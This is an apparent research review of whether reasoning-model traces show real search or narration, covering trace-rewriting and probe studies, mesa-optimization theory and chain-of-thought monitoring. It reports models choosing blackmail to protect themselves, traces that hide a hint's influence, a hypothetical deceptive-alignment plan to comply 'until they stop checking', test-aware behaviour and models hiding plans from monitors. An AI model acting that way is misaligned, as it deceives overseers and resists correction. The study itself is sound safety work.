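Here the answer wasn't settled at the start, and a written change of plan altered it. Interrupting the model to demand an answer did not reveal the importance of sentence 13, because the model couldn't answer correctly until it had done the conversion. Across 20 traces, the interruption method rated calculations as the most important sentences, whereas having the model rewrite the rest of the trace favoured plans and expressions of doubt, including backtracking. Many calculations may have followed from a plan the model had already written.

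This is some of the best evidence that search-like sentences can steer a model to its answer, but it can't show how often they do. Bogdan and colleagues chose ten problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, so its answers were bound to be unsettled at the start. They also left out every sentence after the point where over 98% of continuations gave the same answer.

#### Ideas that grow back

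Rewriting can also understate a sentence's importance. If the model drops the sentence but makes the same point three lines later, the answer won't change, even if the point was essential. In a follow-up paper, *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) kept rewriting until the idea stayed out of the trace. They counted how many rewrites this took and measured the effect on the outcome once the idea was gone.

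In a scenario where models resort to blackmail, apparently to protect themselves, sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after roughly one to four rewrites, and removing them had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail. Sentences that laid out the plan were harder to remove and had more effect on that choice. The stated motive looks like narration, while the stated plan seems to have been part of how the model reached its decision.

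Macar and colleagues also tested a method used in many earlier studies, inserting new text by hand. Handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern barely changed the rate of blackmail, and sentences borrowed from other traces also had little effect. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. The model seems to ignore or overwrite text it did not produce. So when a handmade edit has no effect, that is weak evidence that the original text was narration. Deletions, such as those in the four-in-a-row study, may have a similar problem.

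#### A hint that the trace never mentions

Post-hoc rationalization is the clearest case of an answer settled in advance, and researchers usually provoke it with hints. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They picked 40 questions on which the hint worked and, for each, a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the first part of each trace into a prompt with no hint and let the model finish.

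The more of the trace Macar and colleagues copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the rise was usually gradual. They conclude that the hint nudges many small decisions, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider, rather than fixing the answer at once. In support, they found that hinted traces contained the word "Wait" 30% less often.

The gradual rise doesn't rule out rationalization, though. If the model had chosen B at the start and then written a one-sided case for it, another copy of the model would also become more likely to answer B as it was given more of that case. The experiment shows that the text can carry the hint's influence to a copy that wasn't given the hint. Testing whether the original model could still have changed its answer would require editing the argument while leaving the hint in place.

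### Reading the answer before the model writes it

Another way to find out when an answer is settled is to look for it in the model's activations. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from the beginning of its trace. First, they trained a *probe*, a small classifier, to predict the answer from the activations. Second, they interrupted the model and made it answer. Third, they had another language model read the text so far and report which answer, if any, the first model had reached. They mainly tested DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b.

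On MMLU-Redux, whose questions mostly call for recall, the probe and the forced answer were highly accurate from the start, while the reader of the text caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference in how the probe's and the reader's accuracy rose over the trace. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the easier MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on the harder GPQA-Diamond. The contrast was weaker for gpt-oss-120b, at 0.435 and 0.227.

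Some of the gap on easy questions is inevitable. Before the model writes anything, the reader has no text and is instructed to abstain, while the probe can detect whatever the network has already computed about the question. The early gap therefore shows that the model has a strong first guess that it hasn't stated. Boppana and colleagues call the text that follows "performative", which is accurate if the text presents the model as undecided. When a model writes that it needs to recall what "New World Order" means, and the probe already gives one option a probability over 90%, the sentence is misleading about the model's state.

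But a strong guess isn't necessarily a fixed answer, as one of the paper's examples shows. Asked what a line of code prints in Python 3, DeepSeek-R1 at first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2. After the model had discussed each option, the probe gave that answer a probability of about 90%. At step 38 the model identified the difference between the two versions and switched answers, and the probe's prediction switched too.

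This is expected if the probe is well calibrated, which Boppana and colleagues show it is. When the probe gives an answer a 90% probability, the model should settle on a different one about one time in ten. The probe's readings will look nearly the same whether a model that starts with good guesses actually checks them or only narrates checking them. The two cases differ in what the model would do if a check failed. Combining methods could reveal this difference. A researcher could pick traces in which the probe is confident from the start, have the model rewrite a check until the result contradicts the favoured answer, and see whether the model changes its answer.

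#### Backtracking in confident traces

Boppana and colleagues also asked whether models backtrack when they have no internal doubt. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU-Redux, the probe was at least 90% confident from beginning to end. A language model searched all 522 traces for backtracking, sudden realizations and reconsiderations. These made up 2.0% of the steps in the confident traces and 4.5% in the rest.

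The paper's abstract states that such moments occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in the probe's confidence. That claim is too strong, since the rate in the confident traces is nearly half the rate in the others. The figures do suggest that expressions of doubt carry some information about whether the model is unsure. The reconsiderations in confident traces are also the best candidates so far for narrated backtracking, because the model wrote that it was thinking again while its favoured answer, as far as the probe could tell, did not change.

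The timing is much less clear. On MMLU-Redux, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered about twice as often in the ten steps after a shift in the probe's prediction as at other times, which suggests that the text followed an internal change. gpt-oss-120b tended to reconsider before the shift, as it would if the text were driving the internal change. The pattern also varied with the dataset and the size of the window, and Boppana and colleagues conclude that there is no simple rule.

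### Confidence and the decision to stop

Models often write "Wait" even though they usually keep the answer they first proposed. Cheng and colleagues suspected that how often they do this depends on an internal sense of confidence. They had the model rate its confidence from 0 to 9 after each answer proposal. The difference between the average activations for high and low ratings gave them a "confidence direction" that they could add to the network's activations or subtract from them.

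A word such as "Wait" or "But" immediately followed at least half of the proposals in the middle of a trace, compared with about 2% or fewer of the final ones. Adding the confidence direction at a proposal made such words less likely, and subtracting it made them more likely. When the researchers kept adding it as the model continued from a mid-trace proposal, the model generated about 1,300 fewer tokens on average and made about four fewer proposals. When they kept subtracting it, the model generated about 2,500 more tokens and made nearly five more proposals. Accuracy hardly changed in either case.

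The same internal quantity affects both how confident the model claims to be and whether it keeps checking, so the "Wait" isn't arbitrary. Many searches include a rule for when to stop, and here the rule seems to respond to an evaluation of the candidate answer, though that evaluation is in the activations and the text shows only its effect. But the rule mostly controls how long the model keeps checking one answer, not which answer it chooses.

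Doubt may be more useful early in a trace. Adding a small amount of confidence from the first token shortened traces by 8% to 20%, but Olmo 3's accuracy on a 2026 mathematics competition fell from 80.8% to 75.8%. Waiting 5,000 tokens before adding confidence recovered most of that loss. This would fit a pattern in which models search first and then verify at length. The evidence is thin, however. The competition had 30 problems with four attempts at each, so the drop amounts to six fewer correct answers out of 120, and one of the other two models did worse with the delay than without it.

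Cheng and colleagues caution that steering an internal quantity may change a model's behaviour even if the model doesn't normally rely on that quantity to the same extent. In Olmo 3 and Qwen 3, which were trained with reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the quantity was higher at final proposals than at earlier ones, even without steering. A model trained only to imitate DeepSeek-R1's traces showed no such difference, although the quantity did correlate with how likely the model was to write a backtracking word. Perhaps imitation taught that model to express doubt without teaching it when to stop, but one model isn't enough to tell.

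### Search that leaves no text

Even if the written search was unnecessary, a model that settled on its answer early might have found it by searching in its activations. Some experimental models make this kind of search easier to study because they are designed to reason without words.

Cui and Ye found backtracking on 32% of questions in a 3.5-billion-parameter model that runs through the same layers 30 times. They counted a switch as backtracking only if one option led for at least three consecutive passes, another later led for at least three, and the model ended on the second one. In 72% of the switches, the model switched away from the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. For example, when it was asked what starfish are, "fish" led first and then "echinoderm".

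Cui and Ye compare the 72% with a chance rate of 25%, but the abandoned options in their table are all wrong ones, so the chance rate should be one in three. The pattern is still strong. They describe it as directed error correction, but only 52% of the switches ended on the correct answer, and a slow lookup in which loose associations come up before the right fact would produce much the same record. In the abstract, they also slightly overstate their evidence that harder questions get more exploration. Plausible wrong options made the exploratory phase 54% longer than implausible ones did, so implausible options shortened it by about 35%, not 54%.

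Claims about hidden search can fail the same tests as claims about written search. Coconut is a model that feeds its activations back to itself in place of words, and Coconut's designers argued that it explores many paths at once on logic puzzles. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) retrained Coconut and a similar model, CODI, then cut their wordless reasoning short. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer with none of their six reasoning steps as with all six. Comparable models that reasoned in words needed 47% to 98% of their text before their answers stopped changing.

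The wordless models had done well on these puzzles mainly because of their training. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models that could each answer either directly or after wordless reasoning, the direct answers were at most 0.4 percentage points less accurate on the logic puzzles. On arithmetic problems the models did use some of their hidden steps, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe could decode an ordinary solution from those steps for most of the correct answers. The models were small, with about a billion parameters or fewer, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge that some search might happen while the network processes the question. Their result is a reason not to assume that a model is searching just because its design would allow it to.

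The best evidence for something like search within a single forward pass comes from chess. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, without the explicit tree search that the full program uses. On its own, the network picks a move in one pass. It is a Transformer that handles each square much as a language model handles a token.

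In positions with one clearly best line of play, researchers studying a chess-playing network replaced the activations on individual squares with activations from a slightly different position. The network's choice of move depended unusually strongly on the square where the player's following move would land. Some parts of the network passed information from the squares of later moves back to those of earlier ones. A probe could also identify the following move, two turns ahead counting the opponent's reply, with 92% accuracy. The network had evidently learned to use future moves in choosing the current one.

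That is lookahead, but it doesn't show search, because a network can follow one good line without generating alternatives and rejecting them. The network also learned from an enormous number of chess positions, and language models may have nothing comparable for most of the problems people give them. Still, the result shows that a network can work out consequences several moves ahead before it produces any output. If a reasoning model did the same and then wrote out a deliberation that had no effect on its choice, the deliberation would be narration, even though a real calculation produced the answer.

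## Whether search in a trace makes a model a mesa-optimizer

Years before reasoning models existed, AI safety researchers worried that training might produce a network that searches for ways to achieve an aim its developers never chose. They called such a network a *mesa-optimizer*. Most of them pictured the search happening in the network's activations, where nobody could read it. Reasoning models write something that looks like search in plain text, so it's unclear how far the older theory applies to them.

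### The definition, clause by clause

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". The definition depends on the algorithm the system runs, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching and the cap does none.

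Training is itself a search through possible settings of a network's parameters. Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm the *base optimizer* and its criterion, such as a reward for correct answers, the *base objective*. If the resulting network is also an optimizer, it is a mesa-optimizer, and the criterion by which it picks its outputs is its *mesa-objective*. The mesa-objective is whatever criterion happened to work in training, not one that programmers specified, so it can differ from the base objective. For example, an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red may learn to head for red things. In a maze with blue doors, it would then navigate competently to red things instead of the doors.

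The invented trace for 3, 3, 8 and 8 is a convenient test case. The model writes 8 × 3 = 24, rejects it because an 8 and a 3 are left over, and then finds 8 / (3 − 8/3).

#### Is the text inside the system?

If the system is a single forward pass, the trace is outside it. The passes that generate "that leaves an 8 and a 3 over" together evaluate one candidate, but no single pass needs to compare alternatives. On this view, no amount of search in the trace makes the network a mesa-optimizer.

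If the system is the network plus the loop that feeds its tokens back in, the trace is part of the system's memory and the search is internal. This boundary fits reasoning models better, because training rewards the correct answers that the network reaches while running in the loop. Hubinger and colleagues argue that "statefulness", the ability to save information and recall it later, favours mesa-optimization because it gives a learned algorithm more time to finish a computation. Their example is a recurrent network, which passes activations from one step to the next. A reasoning model can do something similar with tokens.

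A reasoning model has learned its search procedure, even though developers wrote the loop that runs the model. The loop only samples tokens and appends them, and doesn't determine which candidate to try, when to reject it or where to return. In the best chess and Go programs of 2019, programmers had written the tree search by hand and the network supplied only the heuristics. A reasoning model is therefore closer to the idea of a mesa-optimizer than those programs were.

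#### What does it search through?

The obvious search space is the set of formulas that the four numbers allow, or the 3,888 sequences of operations that produce them. The vocabulary is a less useful choice, because each forward pass gives every token a probability without necessarily trying tokens out and scoring the results.

Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization by how many times the optimizer halves the space of possibilities. Picking one sequence out of 3,888 takes about 12 halvings, or 12 bits. The trace contains only two candidates, so if the model chose between them by reading what it had written, the text accounts for about one bit. The other 11 came from something that isn't written in the trace. The process can still count as search, since A\* also ignores most of the space if its estimates are good. But the gap limits how much a reader can learn from the trace about why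 the model chose as it did.

#### Where is the objective?

The prompt explicitly states the objective, which is to make 24 using each number exactly once, but the network has to judge whether a candidate meets it. In A\*, the goal test is code that takes a state and returns yes or no. Here, the network reads the rule and the candidate and writes "so it doesn't count". Strictly speaking, the objective function is the network and the rule together.

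That seems explicit enough. A chess program may also use a neural network to score positions, and we would still say it has an objective function even though nobody can read the weights. But when a network does the scoring, the criterion it applies could differ from the rule in the prompt.

Suppose every puzzle in training had the target 24. A model that learned to reach the target in the prompt and a model that learned to reach 24 would have earned the same rewards. If a user then asks for 22 using 3, 3, 8 and 8, the first model would stop at 3 + 3 + 8 + 8, while the second might write "that's only 22" and keep looking. This is the same failure as with the red doors, except that anyone reading the trace could see the wrong objective.

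A trace-level search therefore fits every clause, provided the text counts as part of the system. Whether a given trace is such a search is a separate question. *Searching for Search (old)*, a rough draft of a forum post about how to find search in Transformers, suggests that if a network really considers a future state when it chooses an action, there should be a causal chain from the activations that represent the state to those that represent the action. In a trace, the corresponding chain runs from the written candidate and its evaluation to the final choice, and experiments that edit traces test for it.

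### Selection and control

Abram Demski wrote *Selection vs Control* (2019) in response to the work on mesa-optimizers. He argues that people use "optimization" for two different things. A *selection* process constructs a candidate, gets feedback on how good it is, and tries again. Bad candidates do no harm, because only the final output matters. A *control* process gets only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, has to steer as it flies, and every adjustment affects what it can do next.

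Selection and control often occur together. A chess program is a controller, since it plays one game and can't take moves back, but it chooses each move by selecting among imagined ones. Demski also points out that a clever search needs some control, because it has to decide which candidate to examine next and each examination uses computing time.

Search in a trace also mixes selection and control. The model can write a bad formula and drop it, so it selects among formulas. But it can't erase a token, each token uses up part of its budget, and what it has written influences what it writes next, so writing the trace is also a control problem. A model that gets into a loop and runs out of tokens has failed at control, even if it judged every candidate correctly.

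A model that can act in the middle of its reasoning may lose options as it explores them. If it considers deleting a file and decides against it, it has rejected a candidate, but if it deletes the file to see what happens, it may not be able to restore it. Two traces might describe the alternatives in the same words even though only one of the models could still choose between them.

Demski says that the definition in the mesa-optimization paper covers selection but not control, and that this "isn't obviously right". A thermostat may represent its target temperature explicitly without searching for anything. A plant pursues complicated ends in a complicated environment with no apparent stored target. He thinks that things become agent-like at some point before they contain a search. He is somewhat confused about the distinction, and suggests that selection and control may be two ways of analysing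 a system rather than two kinds of system.

### Two broader notions

Alex Flint defines an optimizing system as a physical process that moves predictably towards a small set of target states from a wide range of starting points, despite disturbances along the way. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) quotes this as one of the clearest and most popular definitions of optimization. It doesn't mention candidates. One example is a program that finds the square root of 2 by repeatedly correcting a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the program still arrives at the same answer.

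Researchers can disturb a trace in the same way by planting an error in it. A model that searches and rechecks its work may recover and therefore meet Flint's definition, but a model that already has its answer will recover at least as reliably.

A disturbance can also help the model, as when someone supplies a correct solution. According to *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight* (2025), reasoning models often disregard such solutions and go on writing redundant steps. A system moving efficiently towards its target would presumably use the solution. A model following a learned routine regardless of its input would ignore it, but so might a cautious searcher that doesn't trust a solution it didn't find. Macar and colleagues found that models tend to ignore or overwrite inserted text, which complicates both kinds of test.

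*Searching for Search (old)* collects comments by John Wentworth, who defines a *general-purpose search* by its inputs and outputs. Such a search takes a problem or goal from a broad class and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. One way to do this is to list possible actions and evaluate their consequences, but Wentworth calls this "brute force search" and considers it wildly inefficient. Good problem solvers break a problem into subproblems, which they can solve by running the same search with a different goal. They also *relax* problems by ignoring some of the constraints, then use the solution to the easier version as a guide to solving the full one.

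In the invented trace, "8 × 3 = 24" can be read as the solution to a relaxed puzzle in which some numbers may go unused. The final answer, 8 divided by 1/3, is the same multiplication, since dividing by 1/3 is multiplying by 3. The model only had to make 1/3 out of the remaining 3, 3 and 8. On this reading, the rejected candidate helped the model reach the solution, and a coder who marked it only as a failed attempt would have missed that.

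Wentworth's definition is very broad. A reader commenting on *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* objected that it seems to include lookup tables and every other way of solving a problem. Wentworth replied that it excludes methods that work for only a few problems. The definition still includes a model that solves many kinds of problem in its activations and writes a trace that has no effect on its answers.

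| Notion | What it requires | A trace in which the model searched | The same text around a remembered answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues' optimizer | Internal search for outputs that score high on an explicit objective | Yes, if the system includes the text | No |
| Demski's selection | Trying and judging several candidates | Yes | No |
| Demski's control | Steering along one path towards a result | Yes, in choosing what to write next | Possibly |
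| Flint's optimizing system | Reaching the same targets despite disturbances | Only if the model recovers from errors | Yes, and often more reliably |
| Wentworth's general-purpose search | Solving problems from a broad class | Yes, if it also works on new problems | No, if the model only knows this answer |

### Why training might favour search

Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model of when training produces a mesa-optimizer. Suppose the base optimizer has *P* bits of optimization to spend and the environment contains *N* kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training can tune the network's behaviour for each situation directly, or it can spend *f*(*x*) bits on building a network that does *x* bits of searching for itself whenever it runs. Tuning has to be shared among all the situations, while the search is available in full in each one. The best choice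 is therefore the *x* that maximizes

(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*.

If *P* = 10,000 and each bit of searching ability takes 100 bits to build, then with 10 situations the total is 1,000 − 9*x*, so the best network does no searching and relies on tuned habits. With 1,000 situations, the total is 10 + 0.9*x*, so training should use all 10,000 bits for search. Hubinger and colleagues say that the model makes many questionable simplifications, but it shows why variety favours search. Developers train reasoning models on a very wide variety of problems.

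The model also has a limit on *x*, because a network can do only a limited amount of computation when it runs. A long trace raises that limit and removes an obstacle that NicholasKees and janus describe. If a search within one pass needs to evaluate candidates at several points, the network has to learn the evaluation separately for each, because it can't reuse a layer. Across a trace, every pass uses the same weights, so the network can learn an evaluation once and apply it thousands of times.

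Hubinger and colleagues also argue that training tends to favour compact solutions. Listing the turns through one long maze takes many bits, whereas a program that can find a path through any maze is fairly short. Ivan Vendrov disputes this argument in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022). Short programs can be extremely slow. Bogosort, which shuffles a list until it happens to be in order, is probably the shortest sorting program there is. Vendrov says that training selects for the best result from a fixed amount of computation, such as 50 sequential steps with 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results, rather than for the shortest program. Search uses computation that the network could have spent on a better direct response, so he expects training to produce something closer to a bundle of heuristics.

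Wentworth answered that general-purpose heuristics make search more efficient than Vendrov assumes, and that a search that can call itself on subproblems is worth having. Vendrov made an exception for problems with few regularities, such as randomly generated mazes.

Vendrov's argument is about search inside the network and depends on the fixed budget. Reasoning models don't have a fixed budget in this sense, since they can write more tokens when a problem is harder, so his argument gives no reason to expect that training will discourage search in a trace. If anything, it suggests that the network will make quick judgements while the text keeps track of the search. A developer who penalizes long traces to save money would again discourage search in the trace. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on running time to favour heuristics worked out during training over search at the time of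 use.

### The dispute over what counts

Much of the forum discussion in 2022 concerned search within a single forward pass, and readers often replied that this overlooked the obvious case of search in the text a model writes. For example, someone can ask a chatbot to list the legal moves in a chess position, describe where each one leads, and pick the best. If the chatbot follows the instructions, it is plainly searching, though only one move deep. Some of these readers also thought this kind of search was more likely to cause the dangers that people associated with mesa-optimizers.

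The model in the chatbot example does search, but the user supplies the procedure, whereas a mesa-optimizer has to get it from training. R1-Zero comes closer, because its rewards didn't depend on whether it tried alternatives. But it had already learned to predict human text, which is full of people trying alternatives. Hubinger and colleagues anticipated something like this when they suggested that a system that learns to model people, who often act as optimizers, might reuse the same mechanisms to do its own optimizing.

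Vendrov treats search as a matter of degree. A process is more search-like the more candidates it evaluates before returning the best one. A\* and gradient descent are central cases. People solving problems evaluate perhaps a few dozen possibilities directly and rely on analogy for the rest, so he calls their reasoning "not very search-like". The invented trace, with two candidates, would hardly count as search, while the long trace in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet made well over a hundred further attempts after finding the answer would be much more search-like.

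This is a reasonable way to describe an algorithm but a poor measure of how capable or dangerous a model is, because a more skilled model considers fewer candidates. Vendrov similarly says that an infinitely efficient search would never consider a bad option. As a model needed fewer written candidates to form good plans, it would look less like an optimizer by this measure.

*Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a post from a training programme for alignment researchers, takes the more radical position that it isn't meaningful to ask whether Transformers "truly" do mesa-optimization. Attention layers could be said to search, because they scan many inputs and give more weight to some, but this may satisfy the definition without being informative. The post compares networks to a chess grandmaster who has one second to move. She has no time for a sophisticated tree search, but she developed her instincts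 over years in which she did have time, so her choice approximates a search without being one. On this view, networks probably rely on a messy stack of heuristics that gradually improves, with no clear point at which mesa-optimization begins.

On this view, the important question is whether a model can make long-term plans that would lead to catastrophe if it carried them out. The post puts this ability on a spectrum. A language model with a long context that thinks step by step is at the low end. A model that also has a powerful memory and can write plans to a scratchpad or database for later use is in the middle. A system that simulates large parts of the world and searches through the simulations is at the high end. Search in a trace is therefore already on the spectrum, and a reasoning model with tools and persistent files is further along it.

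This shifts attention to what a model can do, which is sensible if the aim is to decide how worried to be. Unlike the narrower question, though, it doesn't distinguish where the planning happens. Two models that plan equally well would occupy the same place on the spectrum, even if one planned in its trace and the other mostly in its activations. A developer would find the first much easier to supervise.

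NicholasKees and janus doubt that anyone knows what to look for. They tried to describe the general class of computation that people worry about, and write that it "quickly becomes clear that we don't even know what 'search' is". People often search through constraints instead of solutions. Someone planning a long trip knows, before settling the details of any route, that they will have to book a flight, and a chess player looks for threats that every good plan must deal with. A researcher who looks only for complete candidate solutions would miss this kind of search.

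Gradient descent adjusts a single candidate, binary search repeatedly discards half the possibilities, and generate-and-test produces whole solutions and discards most of them. A definition of search that covers all three will be too loose to give much help to someone examining a network. It may be more practical to look for parts of a search, such as proposing, comparing and eliminating.

This is a serious problem for work on activations but a smaller one for traces. If a model writes "the answer must involve division", a reader can recognize a constraint even though the sentence names no candidate. Researchers can change the sentence to "the answer can't involve division" to test whether the model's choice depends on it, and they don't need to agree on a definition of search to do so.

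### What follows for deceptive alignment

Hubinger and colleagues consider *deceptive alignment* one of the most dangerous possibilities. A deceptively aligned model has its own objective but has learned enough about the base objective to pursue it in training, because doing so serves its own objective. It may behave differently later.

In its classic form, deceptive alignment requires the model to reason from its goal, and the fact that it is in training, to the conclusion that cooperating now will serve that goal later. If the network itself contains only heuristics, and long chains of reasoning have to pass through the text, the model should have to write down at least part of that argument. A monitor could then look for sentences such as "if I refuse now they'll retrain me, so I'll comply until they stop checking". Vendrov's doubts about inner search support this hope because they make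 a hidden planner seem less likely. Korbak and colleagues' argument about working memory also supports it, since it implies that a long hidden plan would be harder to form.

The agents' traces were useful to the people who investigated the Hugging Face attack, which gives the hope some practical support, although those agents may not have been hiding anything from a reader.

#### The proposals and evaluations stay hidden

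A trace shows which options the model wrote down, but not why it came up with them. In the 24 puzzle, the network did most of the narrowing before it wrote anything. A model asked to suggest ways to make a computer system more secure might never propose one that would restrict its own access. Its trace might still contain a careful and genuine comparison of five options. The model's objective would have affected which options were listed, and a reader would have to notice what was missing. Macar and colleagues found a milder version of this in traces that followed a misleading hint to the wrong answer without mentioning the hint.

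Evaluations have the same weakness. The reader can tell that the model is looking for 24 when the user wants 22 because the model writes down its real reason. If it had written "that doesn't look right" instead, the reader would know that it had rejected the candidate but not what it was looking for.

#### A plan can become a habit

A plan could also disappear from the trace if training makes it instinctive. The grandmaster in *Clarifying mesa-optimization* has instincts that come partly from searches she once carried out in full, and something similar might happen to a model. Suppose that early in training, a model reasons in its trace that it should behave especially well when a task looks like a test, and this earns more reward. Further training could strengthen the behaviour directly, until the model recognizes a test and adjusts in a single forward pass, with no need to work anything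 out in the trace.

Nobody has shown that this happens with deceptive plans. If it did, monitoring a finished model would come too late, and developers would need to read the traces the model wrote during training. The lookahead inside the chess-playing network also shows that a network can do some real planning in a single pass.

#### The text may be narration

A written plan is evidence about a model's behaviour only if the behaviour depends on the plan. In Macar and colleagues' blackmail scenario, a monitor looking for sinister motives would have flagged sentences that had almost no effect on what the model did.

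A harmless-looking trace is even harder to interpret. If the model can do a task only by writing out its intermediate results, a trace that shows no scheming is fairly good evidence that no elaborate scheme was involved. It is weak evidence on an easy task, because the model might have decided what to do without the trace. Deciding whether to deceive someone in a particular case may often be easy, even if carrying out a deception over weeks is not.

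#### Traces may become less readable

All of this assumes that people can read the trace, which could change. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra has greater control over its trace. A model with enough of that control could search in its trace but leave out the revealing parts, as long as it could handle those parts in its activations.

OpenAI found, however, that models became less able to control their traces on request when they thought for longer. The control score of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model also fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning. Among open-weight models, larger ones had more control. Telling models that someone was monitoring them increased their control slightly. OpenAI also searched automatically for prompts that would increase control, but the gains carried over poorly to new kinds of instruction, such as leaving out the spaces between words.

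These results are mildly reassuring about long traces, where a complicated plan would have to be. But a model that is bad at following an odd formatting rule could still be good at keeping a plan out of its trace. The trend with size is also a concern, since developers are making models larger while also training them for longer, and the two changes have opposite effects.

Even perfectly readable traces would help only with harm that a model plans. Demski points out that a system could be severely misaligned as a controller without containing any search, and he doesn't expect such a system to plan a betrayal explicitly. For example, a model might have learned to tell users what they want to hear because that earned approval in training. It could do real damage over many conversations, and a monitor looking for a plan in its traces wouldn't find one.
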